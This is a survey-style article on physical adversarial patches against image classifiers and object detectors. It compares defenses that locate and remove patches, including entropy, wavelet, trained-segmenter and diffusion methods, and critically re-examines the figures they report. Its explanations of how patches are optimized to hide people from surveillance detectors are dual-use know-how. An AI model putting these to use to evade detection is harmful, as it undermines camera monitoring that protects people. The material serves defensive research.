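# Defenses against physical adversarial patches and how well they have held up

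## Adversarial patches and what a defense against them must do

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that occupies one region of an image and causes a computer vision model to make a mistake. An attacker computes the pattern in advance, prints it on something like a sticker, a cardboard plate or a piece of clothing, and puts it in view of a camera. Most of the research concerns image classifiers and object detectors. An image classifier gives a whole image one label, such as "banana". An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence score, which is how an automated surveillance camera picks out people.

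Anyone standing nearby can see the patch. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the attack, argued that this need not hinder the attacker much, because many systems run without a human checking every input and a passer-by may mistake the pattern for art.

### How a patch differs from a faint perturbation

The older kind of attack changes every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines the altered image x* as one that changes a model's answer, f₁(x*) ≠ f₁(x), but not a human annotator's, f₂(x*) = f₂(x), and that lies within a small distance of the original x as the human perceives them. Researchers usually set a limit ε on the change to any single pixel. For example, *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*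 (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that had been trained against changes of up to 4/255, or four steps on the 255-step scale of a digital colour channel.

An attack of this sort suits someone who can edit the image file much better than someone facing a real camera, who would have to control points scattered over the whole scene. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, describe this as hard and expensive. *DPatch* (2018), an early attack on object detectors, dismisses the approach as impractical against web cameras and autonomous vehicles for much the same reason. Faint noise also tends to lose its effect when the viewing angle or lighting changes.

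A patch makes the opposite trade. The attacker gives up almost all of the image and takes complete control of what remains:

x' = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ δ

Here x is the clean image, x' is the attacked one, and δ is the pattern. P is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch region and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula leaves pixels outside the region unchanged and replaces those inside it with δ. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, wrote their attack in this form, and Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, stress that the attacker replaces pixels rather than merely adding noise to them. The formula has no ε to limit how much each pixel can change, so a defense built to absorb small changes has no particular reason to work, as Brown and colleagues warned in 2017. The defender can instead hope to use P, because the attack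 changes pixels only within one limited region.

### Where the attack came from

To find δ, Brown and colleagues paste a trial pattern into many training images at random positions, sizes and angles, and run the classifier on each. They then compute how the probability of the class they want would change with each pixel of the pattern, and nudge the pixels in the direction that raises it. The classifier's own parameters stay fixed throughout. After many repetitions the pattern approximately solves

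maximize over δ: E [ log Pr(target class | x') ]

where the expectation E runs over images, positions and transformations of the patch. Averaging over images makes the patch universal, meaning that one pattern works on scenes the attacker has never seen. Averaging over transformations helps it to survive printing and filming.

In Brown and colleagues' demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labeled a photograph of a tabletop with a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, it labeled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, they inserted a picture of an actual toaster into test images. It was far less effective than the optimized patch, so the patch does not work simply by depicting the target. They conjecture, reasonably, that a classifier learns to detect the most salient item because it must choose one label for a picture that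 may hold several things, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. The sticker had some effect on a phone application that the team had not optimized against, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the image.

Patches optimized against object detectors can hide other objects in the scene. Brown and colleagues had expected a detector to label a toaster patch as a toaster and to detect everything else as usual. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a patch to hide people from YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time. YOLOv2 gives each candidate box an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object. The team pasted trial patches onto people in photographs and minimized the sum of three terms: the highest objectness score in the image, a penalty for abrupt colour changes between neighbouring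 pixels, and a penalty for colours that a common printer cannot reproduce. An attacker who wants the patch to have another property can add a term for it, which is one way attackers later adapted to defenses.

On the Inria set of pedestrian photographs, Thys and colleagues measured recall, the share of people whom the detector reports. Recall without a patch was 100% by construction, because they used the detector's own output on clean images as the list of people to find. A patch of random noise lowered recall to 87.14%, while the optimized patch lowered it to 26.46%, so covering part of the body explains little of the loss. A patch that instead minimized the score for the class "person" lowered recall only to 77.58%.

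These figures come from patches inserted digitally. For the physical test, the team filmed people holding a printed board of about 40 × 40 cm. They reported that it generally worked well when held in the right place, but gave no success rate. The patch transferred poorly to detectors with a very different architecture. Both papers are best read as proofs of concept, and later attackers improved on them.

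### What the attacker wants and knows

Attacks on detectors have two main goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is present, as in the surveillance case. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is absent, usually with a pattern that resembles that object. A hiding patch doesn't have to touch the object it hides. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a pattern that an attacker can place anywhere in the image to make the detector miss every object in it. A defense that searches only within the boxes of suspected people can miss such a patch.

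*LaVAN* optimized a separate patch for each combination of image, target class and position, rather than a single universal one. It reached its confidence target in 79% of the configurations it tried, but it used pixel values that no valid image can contain, so the patches could not have been printed. Universal patches are harder to make, and Brown and colleagues note that they must be considerably larger to work reliably, especially against a model the attacker has not seen.

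In a white-box attack, the attacker optimizes the patch with full access to the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and may optimize the patch on other models in the hope that it will also work on the target, as Brown and colleagues did when they trained a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. An adaptive attacker knows both the model and the defense. Zhang and colleagues optimize a non-adaptive patch on the undefended detector and then test it on the defended one, but they optimize an adaptive patch on the detector with its defense switched on. Papers sometimes use "white-box" for an attacker who knows the model but not the defense, and a defense that withstands this attacker may well fail against an adaptive one.

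Together, these conditions make up the threat model, the stated limits on what the attacker may do. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses a typical one for image classification. The attacker places one square patch anywhere in the image (any mask P from an agreed set of positions), fills it with any pixel values (any δ), and knows the defense and the model completely. The defender may assume that the patch is no larger than an estimated size.

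### How large a patch is

In research on provable defenses, the usual patch covers about 2% of the image. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses a square of 32 × 32 pixels, which covers 2.04% of a 224 × 224 image, a standard input size for classifiers. Xiang and colleagues test squares that cover 1%, 2% and 3% of the image.

In work on person detectors, patch size is measured differently. The patch scales with the person, and its side is commonly one fifth of the diagonal of the person's box. If the box is 50 pixels wide and 120 tall, its diagonal is 130 pixels, so the patch is 26 × 26. That patch covers about 11% of the box but only 0.4% of a 416 × 416 image. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what area it refers to, and this matters because larger patches can weaken a defense considerably.

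### How researchers measure a defense

Three basic numbers describe how well a defended classifier performs. Clean accuracy, which some papers call standard accuracy, is the share of patch-free images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no patch within the threat model can change the label.

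The accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between robust accuracy, which a better attack might lower, and certified accuracy, which leaves out images that may be safe but have no proof. In 2021, for example, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. So for about 62 images in 100, no permitted patch can produce a wrong label. For about 22 more, the model is right on the clean image but there is no proof, and these two figures don't show how many of them an attacker could flip.

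Detectors need other measures because they can both miss real objects and report ones that aren't there. Researchers usually count a reported box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. Average precision (AP) then combines the share of real objects found with the share of reports that are correct, across all confidence thresholds, into a score from 0 to 100. A higher AP under attack means a better defense.

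Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds, so lower is better for the defender. The definition of success varies. In Zhang and colleagues' physical tests, a hiding attack succeeds if the detector reports no person box with both an IoU and a confidence above 0.5. AP and ASR can therefore diverge. If the detector finds the person with a confidence of only 0.3, the attack counts as a success, but the detector keeps some of its AP.

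A defense succeeds if the object detector finds the person after the defense has been applied. Some papers have instead measured success by how accurately the defense locates the patch. The results of *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 11 defenses, are good reason to distrust that measure. NAPGuard, a trained patch detector, located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which relies on a generative model and was only average at locating patches.

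### Tested defenses and proven ones

The evidence for an empirical defense comes from tests against particular attacks, so a defense that stops all of them may still fail against a new one. Salman and colleagues note that stronger adaptive attacks broke several early empirical defenses, and they give this as the motivation for certified defenses.

A certified defense comes with a proof. For certified recovery, the proof shows that the defended model returns the correct label for every patched version of an image that the threat model allows, whatever the attacker knows. Certified detection is weaker because the model may raise an alarm instead of returning the correct label. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can then force the model to raise the alarm all the time, which is a serious problem for a driverless car with no human to take over. An alarm may be enough where a guard is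 watching the screen.

The proof covers only the patches that the threat model describes, so it may not cover a patch larger than the assumed size. It also requires the correct label, which researchers have for their test images but a camera operator does not have for new ones. Certified accuracy therefore estimates how often the model will withstand the worst attack the threat model permits. Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee the answer on any individual real-world image.

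### What the main approaches bet on

Each family of defenses relies on some fact about patches that the attacker supposedly cannot avoid.

- The patch leaves a trace in the image: Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *PatchZero*, observe that patches tend to be highly textured and unlike natural pictures, so a defense can find the region and blank it out.
- The patch produces abnormal activations inside the network: Yu and colleagues find unusually large feature vectors at the patch's position and cap their size.
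- A model can learn to ignore patches if its training includes them, although Metzen et al. (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training Against Universal Patches*, point out that this is expensive, because the best patch changes whenever the model's parameters do.
- The patch's reach can be bounded: in *PatchGuard* (2020) each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image, its receptive field, so a small patch can corrupt only a limited number of features, and a proof becomes possible.

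## Locating the patch from gradients, saliency, entropy, frequency or a trained detector

The most direct defense is to find the patch and remove it before the image reaches the vision model. A locator marks the suspect pixels in a mask, and a second step paints over or blurs them. The model stays unchanged, so an operator can put the same defense in front of any detector already in service. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with training the model on patches, which requires costly retraining whenever a new attack emerges. A person can also check the mask. For example, a guard who gets an alarm can see whether the marked region is a printed board or just a busy shop window.

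Removing the patch should also protect objects it does not touch. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) explain in *Segment and Complete* that a patch can affect these objects because object detectors use an object's surroundings as evidence. Blanking out the patch also loses little information, because a printed patch already hides whatever is behind it.

The best evidence for the approach is a test in which Xu and colleagues gave their defense the exact position of the patch. On ImageNet, patches covering 2% of the image cut a classifier's accuracy from 81.62% to 14.35%, and filling the known region with the average colour restored accuracy to 81.42%. On PASCAL VOC, a standard test set for object detection, patches of 120 × 120 pixels cut average precision (AP) from 49.2 on clean images to 6.5, and the same procedure raised it to 43.0. Some of the remaining loss probably comes from patches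 that overlapped the objects.

When the patch is small, the defense's success depends almost entirely on the locator. The locator can fail by missing the patch or by marking part of the ordinary scene that the model needs for a correct prediction.

### Saliency maps and image gradients

In 2018, Jamie Hayes proposed digital watermarking, one of the first methods for locating a patch. It starts from a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the classifier's prediction. A successful patch has to dominate that prediction, so the defense looks for an unnaturally dense region of high scores, covers it, and classifies the image again.

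On a clean image, the most influential region is usually the object, so masking that region can hide the object. Hayes reported a 12% drop in clean accuracy on 400 images. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli repeated the test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and clean accuracy fell from 75.61% to 52.77%. The defended classifier did better, at 67.70%, when a LaVAN patch covered 2% of the image, presumably because the patch drew the mask away from the object.

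Their own defense, local gradients smoothing, ignores the classifier and examines only the pixels. "Gradient" here means how sharply brightness changes from one pixel to the next. With a and b as the horizontal and vertical directions, its size at each pixel is

‖∇x‖ = √( (∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)² )

The defense rescales these values so that the smallest in the image becomes 0 and the largest 1. It then divides the map into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels, keeps the values in blocks whose average exceeds 0.1, and sets all others to zero. Call the result ḡ. The last step darkens the image wherever ḡ is high:

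T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λḡ)

The strongest setting is λ = 2.3, with λḡ clipped to lie between 0 and 1. A pixel with ḡ = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel with ḡ above about 0.43 turns black. Without the block step, the formula would darken every sharp edge, including those the classifier needs.

Against LaVAN patches, this raised accuracy from 11.00% to 70.90% when the patch covered 2% of the image, and from 0.78% to 69.37% when it covered 4%. Clean accuracy fell from 75.61% to 71.05%. A weaker setting, λ = 1.5, kept clean accuracy at 72.72%, but accuracy against the 4% patches was only 55.67%. The test somewhat favored the defense because the team placed the patches along the image border, where they rarely cover the object.

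Naseer and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which runs the defense normally but ignores it when computing how to adjust the patch. The attack succeeded on 18% of 1,000 images, compared with 88% when the classifier had no defense. But when Liu and colleagues used the same kind of attack on object detectors, the defense gave almost no protection.

### Entropy, mutual information and recompression

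Jedi, which Tarchoun and colleagues published in 2023, replaces sharp edges with entropy as the sign of a patch. The entropy of a small window measures how varied its pixel values are:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where p(v) is the share of pixels in the window that have the value v. A window of one flat colour has an entropy of 0 bits, and a window in which 256 grey levels are equally common has 8. An optimized patch tends to score high because the attacker sets its pixels individually.

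*SpaNN* (2025), which adapts Jedi to raise alarms, describes how Jedi works. Jedi slides a window over the image to produce an entropy map. It computes a threshold from this map and from statistics of clean images, then discards everything below that threshold. The remaining areas are often fragments, so an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, completes them into a plausible patch shape. Jedi then fills in that shape from its surroundings. In the alarm version, the model classifies the image before and after filling, and a changed answer counts as an attack. According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, Jedi was reported to locate 90% of patches on average and reverse up to 94% of successful attacks.

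Many harmless things, such as foliage or gravel, also have high entropy. When Jing and colleagues retested Jedi on pictures of pedestrians, its results varied widely between patches. With the detector YOLOv3, Jedi raised AP from 42.36 to 75.79 against one naturalistic patch, but lowered it from 78.80 to 59.76 against one of Thys and colleagues' printable patches. Jing and colleagues also had to retune Jedi's entropy settings for some patches.

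Their own defense, PAD, is an attempt to do without settings fitted to known patches or clean data. It relies on two signs. The first is that the scene around a patch says little about what is in it. PAD measures this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing window B reduces uncertainty about window A:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

The method computes the mutual information between each image window and its four neighbours, then averages the results. Two adjacent windows showing a brick wall should share a lot of information, even though both have high entropy, whereas a patch and the coat beside it should share little. Low mutual information should therefore mark the patch, but the published equations keep the high values and show no step that reverses the scale.

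The second sign is a difference in image quality, because a pasted patch has usually been compressed differently from the photograph around it. PAD resaves the image as a JPEG at several quality settings and measures how much each pixel changes. Regions that were compressed differently change by different amounts. This method comes from the detection of forged photographs.

PAD weights the two maps equally, keeps the top fifth of the combined scores, then removes stray dots and fills holes. Next it runs the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that outlines every region in a picture. If the suspect area covers at least half of an outlined region, PAD blacks out the whole region.

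With the Faster R-CNN detector, PAD raised AP from 50.37 to 84.55 against one printable patch. Against six naturalistic patches, it raised AP from a range of 47.66–74.30 to 68.40–89.21. AP on clean images barely changed, from 96.13 to 96.11. The gains were less consistent with YOLOv5s, where AP against one naturalistic patch rose only from 35.96 to 42.01.

These digital tests overstate how useful the compression sign is against printed patches. When a camera photographs a printed patch, the patch and the scene go through the same lens and compression. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in quality may then weaken, so PAD would rely more on mutual information. In their test on 1,100 photographs of people holding printed patches, PAD outperformed Jedi and Segment and Complete. But the main paper reports no adaptive attack. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D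 Object Detection* (2025) found that on high-resolution driving images, PAD often missed the patch or marked buildings instead.

### Adversarial Spectrum Defense

A locator tuned to fine noise can overlook a patch made of large blocks of colour, because such a patch may contain little fine detail. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, April 2026) presents Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), which measures contrast at several scales instead. ASD was built for patches and for adversarial clothing, where the pattern covers the whole garment.

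The tool is the Haar wavelet transform, which takes pixels in pairs. For a pair (p, q) it computes an approximation and a detail:

A = (p + q)/√2  D = (q − p)/√2

The approximations form a new row half as long, and the transform repeats the operation on that row. Here are three rows of four pixels with the same average brightness, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

| Row | Pixels | Level 1 details | Level 2 detail | Final approximation |
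|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Narrow stripes | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Wide stripes | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the wide stripes, the level 1 pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and neither has any internal contrast. Their approximations are 0 and 1.41, and the difference between them appears at level 2. A locator that checked only level 1 could not distinguish the wide stripes from the flat row.

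In a two-dimensional image, the wavelet transform works on blocks of 2 × 2 values. Each block yields three details, which compare right with left, bottom with top, and one diagonal with the other. The Fourier transform also separates fine from coarse contrast, but it does so for the whole image and does not show where the contrast is. When Zhang, Chang and colleagues used the Fourier transform in ASD instead, AP against a square patch was 55.50, compared with 88.00 for the wavelet transform and 55.46 with no masking.

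ASD uses the transform as follows.

1. It converts the image to grey and applies up to three levels of the transform.
2. At each position and level, it takes the square root of the sum of the three squared details and averages the result over a 3 × 3 neighbourhood.
3. It marks the position if this value exceeds a threshold, which is 0.17 at level 1, 0.34 at level 2 and 0.68 at level 3. The threshold doubles because the two-dimensional transform doubles the scale of the values at each level.
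4. It enlarges the masks to the size of the image and takes their union, so a pixel counts as suspect if any level marked it.
5. It blurs the suspect pixels.

The coarser levels can mistake the outline of a small, distant person for a patch and blur the whole person. ASD therefore runs the detector on the original image and on three versions processed with one, two and three levels, then merges the boxes and drops duplicates. Merging suits a defense against hiding attacks, because the detector only has to find the person in one of the four versions. It should be less suitable against appearing attacks, because a false object detected in any version would also survive the merge. The team's detector tests all used attacks that hide people.

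The flat row in the table suggests that an attacker could get around the mask by keeping the pattern's contrast low. Zhang, Chang and colleagues therefore put an existing Faster R-CNN detector behind the mask, adversarially trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel. The training is supposed to handle patterns too weak for the mask to catch, leaving the mask to deal with strong ones.

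They support this division of labour with a proof that if no pixel changes by more than ε, no detail at level i changes by more than 2ⁱε. From this they conclude the converse, that an attacker who keeps the details small must also keep the pixel changes small, and so stays within the range the detector was trained for. The converse is false in general. A flat grey patch on a black shirt changes every pixel by half the brightness scale, yet every detail inside it is zero. The combination therefore has to be justified by experiments.

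The experiments are fairly encouraging. The team designed three adaptive attacks. One followed the gradients through both the mask and the detector, another added a penalty on the wavelet details, and the third confined the patch to a brightness band 0.17 wide, which should keep it below the threshold. With an ordinary detector behind the mask, the brightness-band attack was the most effective, and AP was 58.78 against a square patch. With the adversarially trained detector, AP was 92.71 under the same attack and 88.00 under the wavelet-penalty attack, the most effective of the three. Patches optimized against the adversarially trained detector also had stronger contrast than ordinary image regions at all six scales the team measured, which made them easier to find.

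The table below shows AP against the strongest adaptive attack the team found for each defense. The detector is always the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN. The first two attacks use patches, and the last two cover the clothing. The means are calculated from the four scores.

| Added defense | Square patch | Patch on T-shirt | Tiled clothing texture | Camouflage clothing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
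| None | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 | 33.43 |
| Segment and Complete | 55.46 | 9.01 | 26.05 | 40.98 | 32.88 |
| Jedi | 72.04 | 30.17 | 28.59 | 40.65 | 42.86 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 63.27 | 35.41 | 44.63 | 44.10 | 46.85 |
| NAPGuard | 82.13 | 36.84 | 27.57 | 41.31 | 46.96 |
| ASD | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 | 68.69 |

The paper's headline claim is that ASD outperforms earlier defenses by 21.73%. That figure is a gain in AP points, from NAPGuard's 46.96 to ASD's 68.69. The relative improvement is about 46%.

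On another detector, YOLOv8, ASD led previous defenses by 4.67 points, not the 10.15 that Zhang, Chang and colleagues report. Their figure compares ASD, which averaged 57.81, only with adversarial training alone, which averaged 47.66. In their own results, local gradients smoothing with the same training averaged 53.14, and it did better than ASD against the camouflage clothing. On a third detector, FCOS, ASD did lead by 21.78 points.

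Neither half of the defense is sufficient on its own. On an ordinary Faster R-CNN, ASD averaged 34.88 over the four attacks, and only 4.71 against the camouflage clothing. However, the defense's designers devised these attacks themselves, and they chose the threshold by its performance against the same square-patch attack that they report.

The physical test provides little evidence about ASD itself. The team ran 192 video frames of people wearing each of the two kinds of adversarial clothing through the defended detector and reported an AP of 100 for both, but adversarial training without ASD reached 99.01 and 100. The makers of the clothes had optimized them against an undefended detector, so the attack wasn't adaptive.

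### Training a network to find patches

All of these signals depend on an assumption about what a patch looks like. The alternative is to train a network on patched images to find the patches. Ad-YOLO, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2021, does this inside the object detector. It adds "patch" to the classes that YOLOv2 recognizes, so the detector draws boxes around patches as well as people. This is simple, but it requires changing and retraining the detector, and avoiding that is one of the main reasons to use a defense that locates patches.

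Segment and Complete locates patches with a separate segmenter that estimates each pixel's probability of belonging to a patch. Liu and colleagues first trained the segmenter on images with patches made to fool the object detector. They then generated patches that attack the segmenter and trained it on those. This second stage needs no object labels because the researchers know where they placed each patch.

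An attacker may still persuade the segmenter to miss part of a patch, and the second component, shape completion, addresses this. Let M̂ be the segmenter's mask and M the true mask of a square patch with side s. Let d(M̂, M) be the number of pixels on which the two differ. The guarantee is:

if d(M̂, M)/s² ≤ γ, the completed mask covers every pixel of M.

The algorithm considers every s × s square in the image and masks all those that differ from the segmenter's mask M̂ by at most γs² pixels. If the segmenter's error is within this limit, the true patch is one of the masked squares. For a patch of 100 × 100 pixels and γ = 0.3, the segmenter could get 3,000 pixels wrong and the patch would still be completely masked.

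The guarantee applies only to a square patch whose side length is on a list chosen in advance (25, 50, 75, 100 or 125 pixels in one test). More importantly, the segmenter's error must stay within the limit γ, and nothing in the proof prevents an attacker from pushing it higher. γ cannot be very large, because at γ = 1 the algorithm would black out the whole image even if the segmenter's mask were empty. In practice the algorithm starts with a low γ and raises it until some mask appears. If a false alarm elsewhere produces a mask first, the search stops and the guarantee may not cover the real patch. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the removal of the patch and not the detector's output, so Segment and Complete remains an empirical defense.

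In its own tests on 1,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, an adaptive 100 × 100 patch cut the undefended detector's AP from 49.0 to 14.4. With the defense, AP under the same attack was 44.0, and clean AP was unchanged. Most of the gain came from training the segmenter against attacks on it, which raised AP from 18.7 to 40.5. Shape completion added the last 3.5 points.

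Liu and colleagues tested printed patches using APRICOT, a set of photographs of real scenes that each contain a patch made for an appearing attack. They trained the segmenter on photographs of 54 of these patches and tested it on 138 photographs of six others. The defense reduced ASR from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 successful attacks to three. PAD reached 2.27% on the same part of the collection without training on any patches. Because so few attacks succeeded even without a defense, we can hardly tell from these results which of the two works better.

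A trained locator may also recognize only the kind of patch it was trained on. In Jing and colleagues' comparison, Segment and Complete located every noise-like patch, but it located at most 1.33% of the patches for five of the six naturalistic designs. PAD located between 31.16% and 81.49% of the patches for each of the six.

PatchZero, by Xu and colleagues, follows much the same plan. A segmentation network produces a mask of the patch. The defense enlarges the mask by a few pixels to catch the patch's edges, then fills the masked area with the dataset's average pixel value. Training again has two stages. In the first, the patches attack only the classifier or detector. In the second, they also attack the segmentation network, and the team generates new patches at every training step. Starting with the harder attack would not work well, because an untrained segmentation network gives the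 attacker misleading gradients.

Xu and colleagues tested PatchZero with and without an adaptive attacker. On ImageNet, it reached 75.60% accuracy against a patch optimized only on the classifier, but 55.46% against one optimized on the whole pipeline. A perfect mask would have given about 81%, so errors in locating the patch account for nearly all of the shortfall. On PASCAL VOC, the adaptive attack reduced AP from 41.5 to 35.1, compared with 43.0 for a perfect mask. The PASCAL VOC test limited the attacker to changing each pixel by 0.3 of the full range, but someone printing a physical patch need not stay within that limit.

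Small errors in the mask can cause much larger drops in accuracy. On RESISC-45, a set of aerial photographs, the locator found 99.8% of patch pixels against the simpler attack and 98.8% against the adaptive one, but accuracy dropped from 85.0% to 76.4%. Xu and colleagues note that the few remaining pixels, especially along the patch's border, can still influence the result. They also show a patch that the locator missed entirely because its texture resembled the background.

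NAPGuard (2024), the most accurate locator in the 2025 benchmark, is an object detector trained on a purpose-built set of patched images, mainly to find naturalistic patches. It draws boxes around patches, and the defense masks what is inside. Zhang, Chang and colleagues point out that its designers had not evaluated it against adaptive attacks. When they ran such attacks on an ordinary Faster R-CNN defended by NAPGuard, AP was 47.00 against the square patch, up from 36.99 with no defense, but 2.17 against the tiled clothing texture. A pattern that covers a whole garment has no obvious edge for a patch detector to draw a box around. Image resolution also affects NAPGuard's performance. On high-resolution driving images, *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* found that it often drew its boxes too small or missed the patch altogether.

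## Reconstructing the image with inpainting and generative models

Once a defense has located a patch, it has to replace it. A flat colour removes the attacker's pixels but leaves a rectangle that looks unlike any natural scene, sometimes across the object the model should recognize. Restoration instead fills the region with content that fits the surrounding picture. It can also repair some of the damage when the defense marks a harmless region by mistake.

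No method can recover what the patch covered, because the camera never recorded it. A generator fills the area with plausible content, based on the surroundings and the photographs in its training data. That content is probably close enough to the truth for a classifier if the patch covers brick wall or the middle of a coat, but a number plate or a pair of eyes can be filled in many equally plausible ways, nearly all of them wrong.

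### Black, grey, blurred or repainted

Blacking or greying out the masked region discards everything in it. Blurring keeps the coarse colours, which may include part of the attack. Classical inpainting, which Jedi uses, extends the surrounding colours inward from the edge of the mask. Generative filling uses a network to create new content.

Zheng and colleagues compared black, grey and inpainted filling across nine defenses. Black did better than grey, and inpainting helped some defenses and hurt others. They concluded that the choice of filling matters little compared with the quality of the defense, and that slow, precise restoration is unnecessary when the aim is only to remove the patch. They left blurring out of the comparison. When they tested local gradients smoothing, they replaced its smoothing step with ordinary filling, arguing that most patches are already smooth because attackers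 penalize abrupt colour changes.

In a different test, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect, reported in *False Positives Matter*. Their defense, SATED, fills the patch with a generative model. They kept SATED's method of locating patches and changed only the filling. The table gives AP for each patch under the paper's own labels, with means calculated from the five scores. The Navier–Stokes method is a classical inpainting algorithm that uses equations from fluid dynamics.

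| Patch | Black | Navier–Stokes | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBJ | 89.9 | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| P1 | 83.8 | 79.6 | 90.6 |
| P2 | 79.3 | 87.1 | 92.6 |
| P3 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 91.8 |
| T-SEA | 77.2 | 76.5 | 80.8 |
| Mean | 82.0 | 83.3 | 89.4 |

Classical inpainting did better than a black fill on two patches and worse on three, which agrees with the benchmark. Only generative filling did better than black on every patch. The larger effect is probably due in part to SATED's unusually accurate masks, since the choice of fill hardly matters when a mask misses most of the patch.

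The benefit of restoration also depends on patch size. When Xu and colleagues tested small patches in known positions, filling them with a flat colour brought accuracy almost back to its clean value, so restoration could add little.

### DIFFender

A diffusion model is a generative network that learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in many small steps. DiffPure, an older defense, uses one against faint perturbations. It adds noise to the whole image to obscure the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise.

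*DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) found that adding noise to an image and then removing it with a diffusion model fails against patches. At noise ratios of 0.15 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the patch survived. At 0.7 and 0.9, the structure of the scene was lost as well. But at about 0.5, the model restored the ordinary scene fairly consistently, while its results inside the patch differed from one run to the next. The paper suggests, as a possible explanation, that patches lie too far from the natural images the model has learned.

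DIFFender uses these differences to find the patch, and then uses the same diffusion model to paint over it:

1. It adds noise to the image at a ratio of 0.5.
2. The model estimates the noise-free image twice, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt. Each estimate takes a single step, so it is blurry but quick.
3. DIFFender repeats this three times, averages the differences between the paired estimates, and marks the pixels where the average exceeds a threshold.
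4. It smooths the mask and enlarges it slightly.
5. The model repaints the masked region, this time through the full series of steps, with a prompt such as "clean".

If a and b are the estimates with and without the prompt, the mask is

M̂ = Binarize( (1/3) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| )

Kang and colleagues replace each handwritten prompt with 16 adjustable vectors and tune these on eight attacked images, leaving the diffusion model unchanged. The tuning minimizes the sum of three errors: the difference between the estimated and true masks, the pixel difference between the restored and clean images, and the difference between the features that a network computes from those two images. On the Inception-v3 classifier, accuracy against the kind of patch used in tuning rose from 77.9% with handwritten prompts to 88.3% with the tuned vectors.

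The main test used 512 ImageNet images that the undefended classifier labeled correctly, with patches covering 5% of each image. The table shows Inception-v3's accuracy in percent. For the first two attacks, the team optimized the patches through each defense, using approximate gradients where a defense has no usable ones. GDPA optimizes both the position and content of the patch, and the last attack optimizes only the position of an ordinary sticker to do the most harm.

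| Defense | Clean | Brown's patch | LaVAN | GDPA | Sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 64.8 | 39.8 |
| DiffPure | 65.2 | 10.5 | 15.2 | 67.6 | 44.9 |
| Jedi | 92.2 | 67.6 | 20.3 | 74.6 | 47.7 |
| Segment and Complete | 92.8 | 84.2 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 41.0 |
| DIFFender, region set to zero | 86.3 | 84.0 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 48.0 |
| DIFFender | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

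Restoration added between 4.3 and 5.5 points under attack. It also added 5.1 points on clean images, where there is no patch to remove, so that gain must come from repairing regions that DIFFender had marked by mistake. Without restoration, DIFFender was no better than Segment and Complete against Brown's patch. Ordinary stickers still fooled the classifier on almost half of the images.

Larger patches leave less of the scene to restore from. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the DIFFender work, reports 88.3% accuracy for patches covering 5% of the image, 70.5% at 10% and 56.6% at 15%. Segment and Complete fell to 34.8% at 15%. The paper also adapts DIFFender to infrared cameras by learning an additional prompt from ten infrared images.

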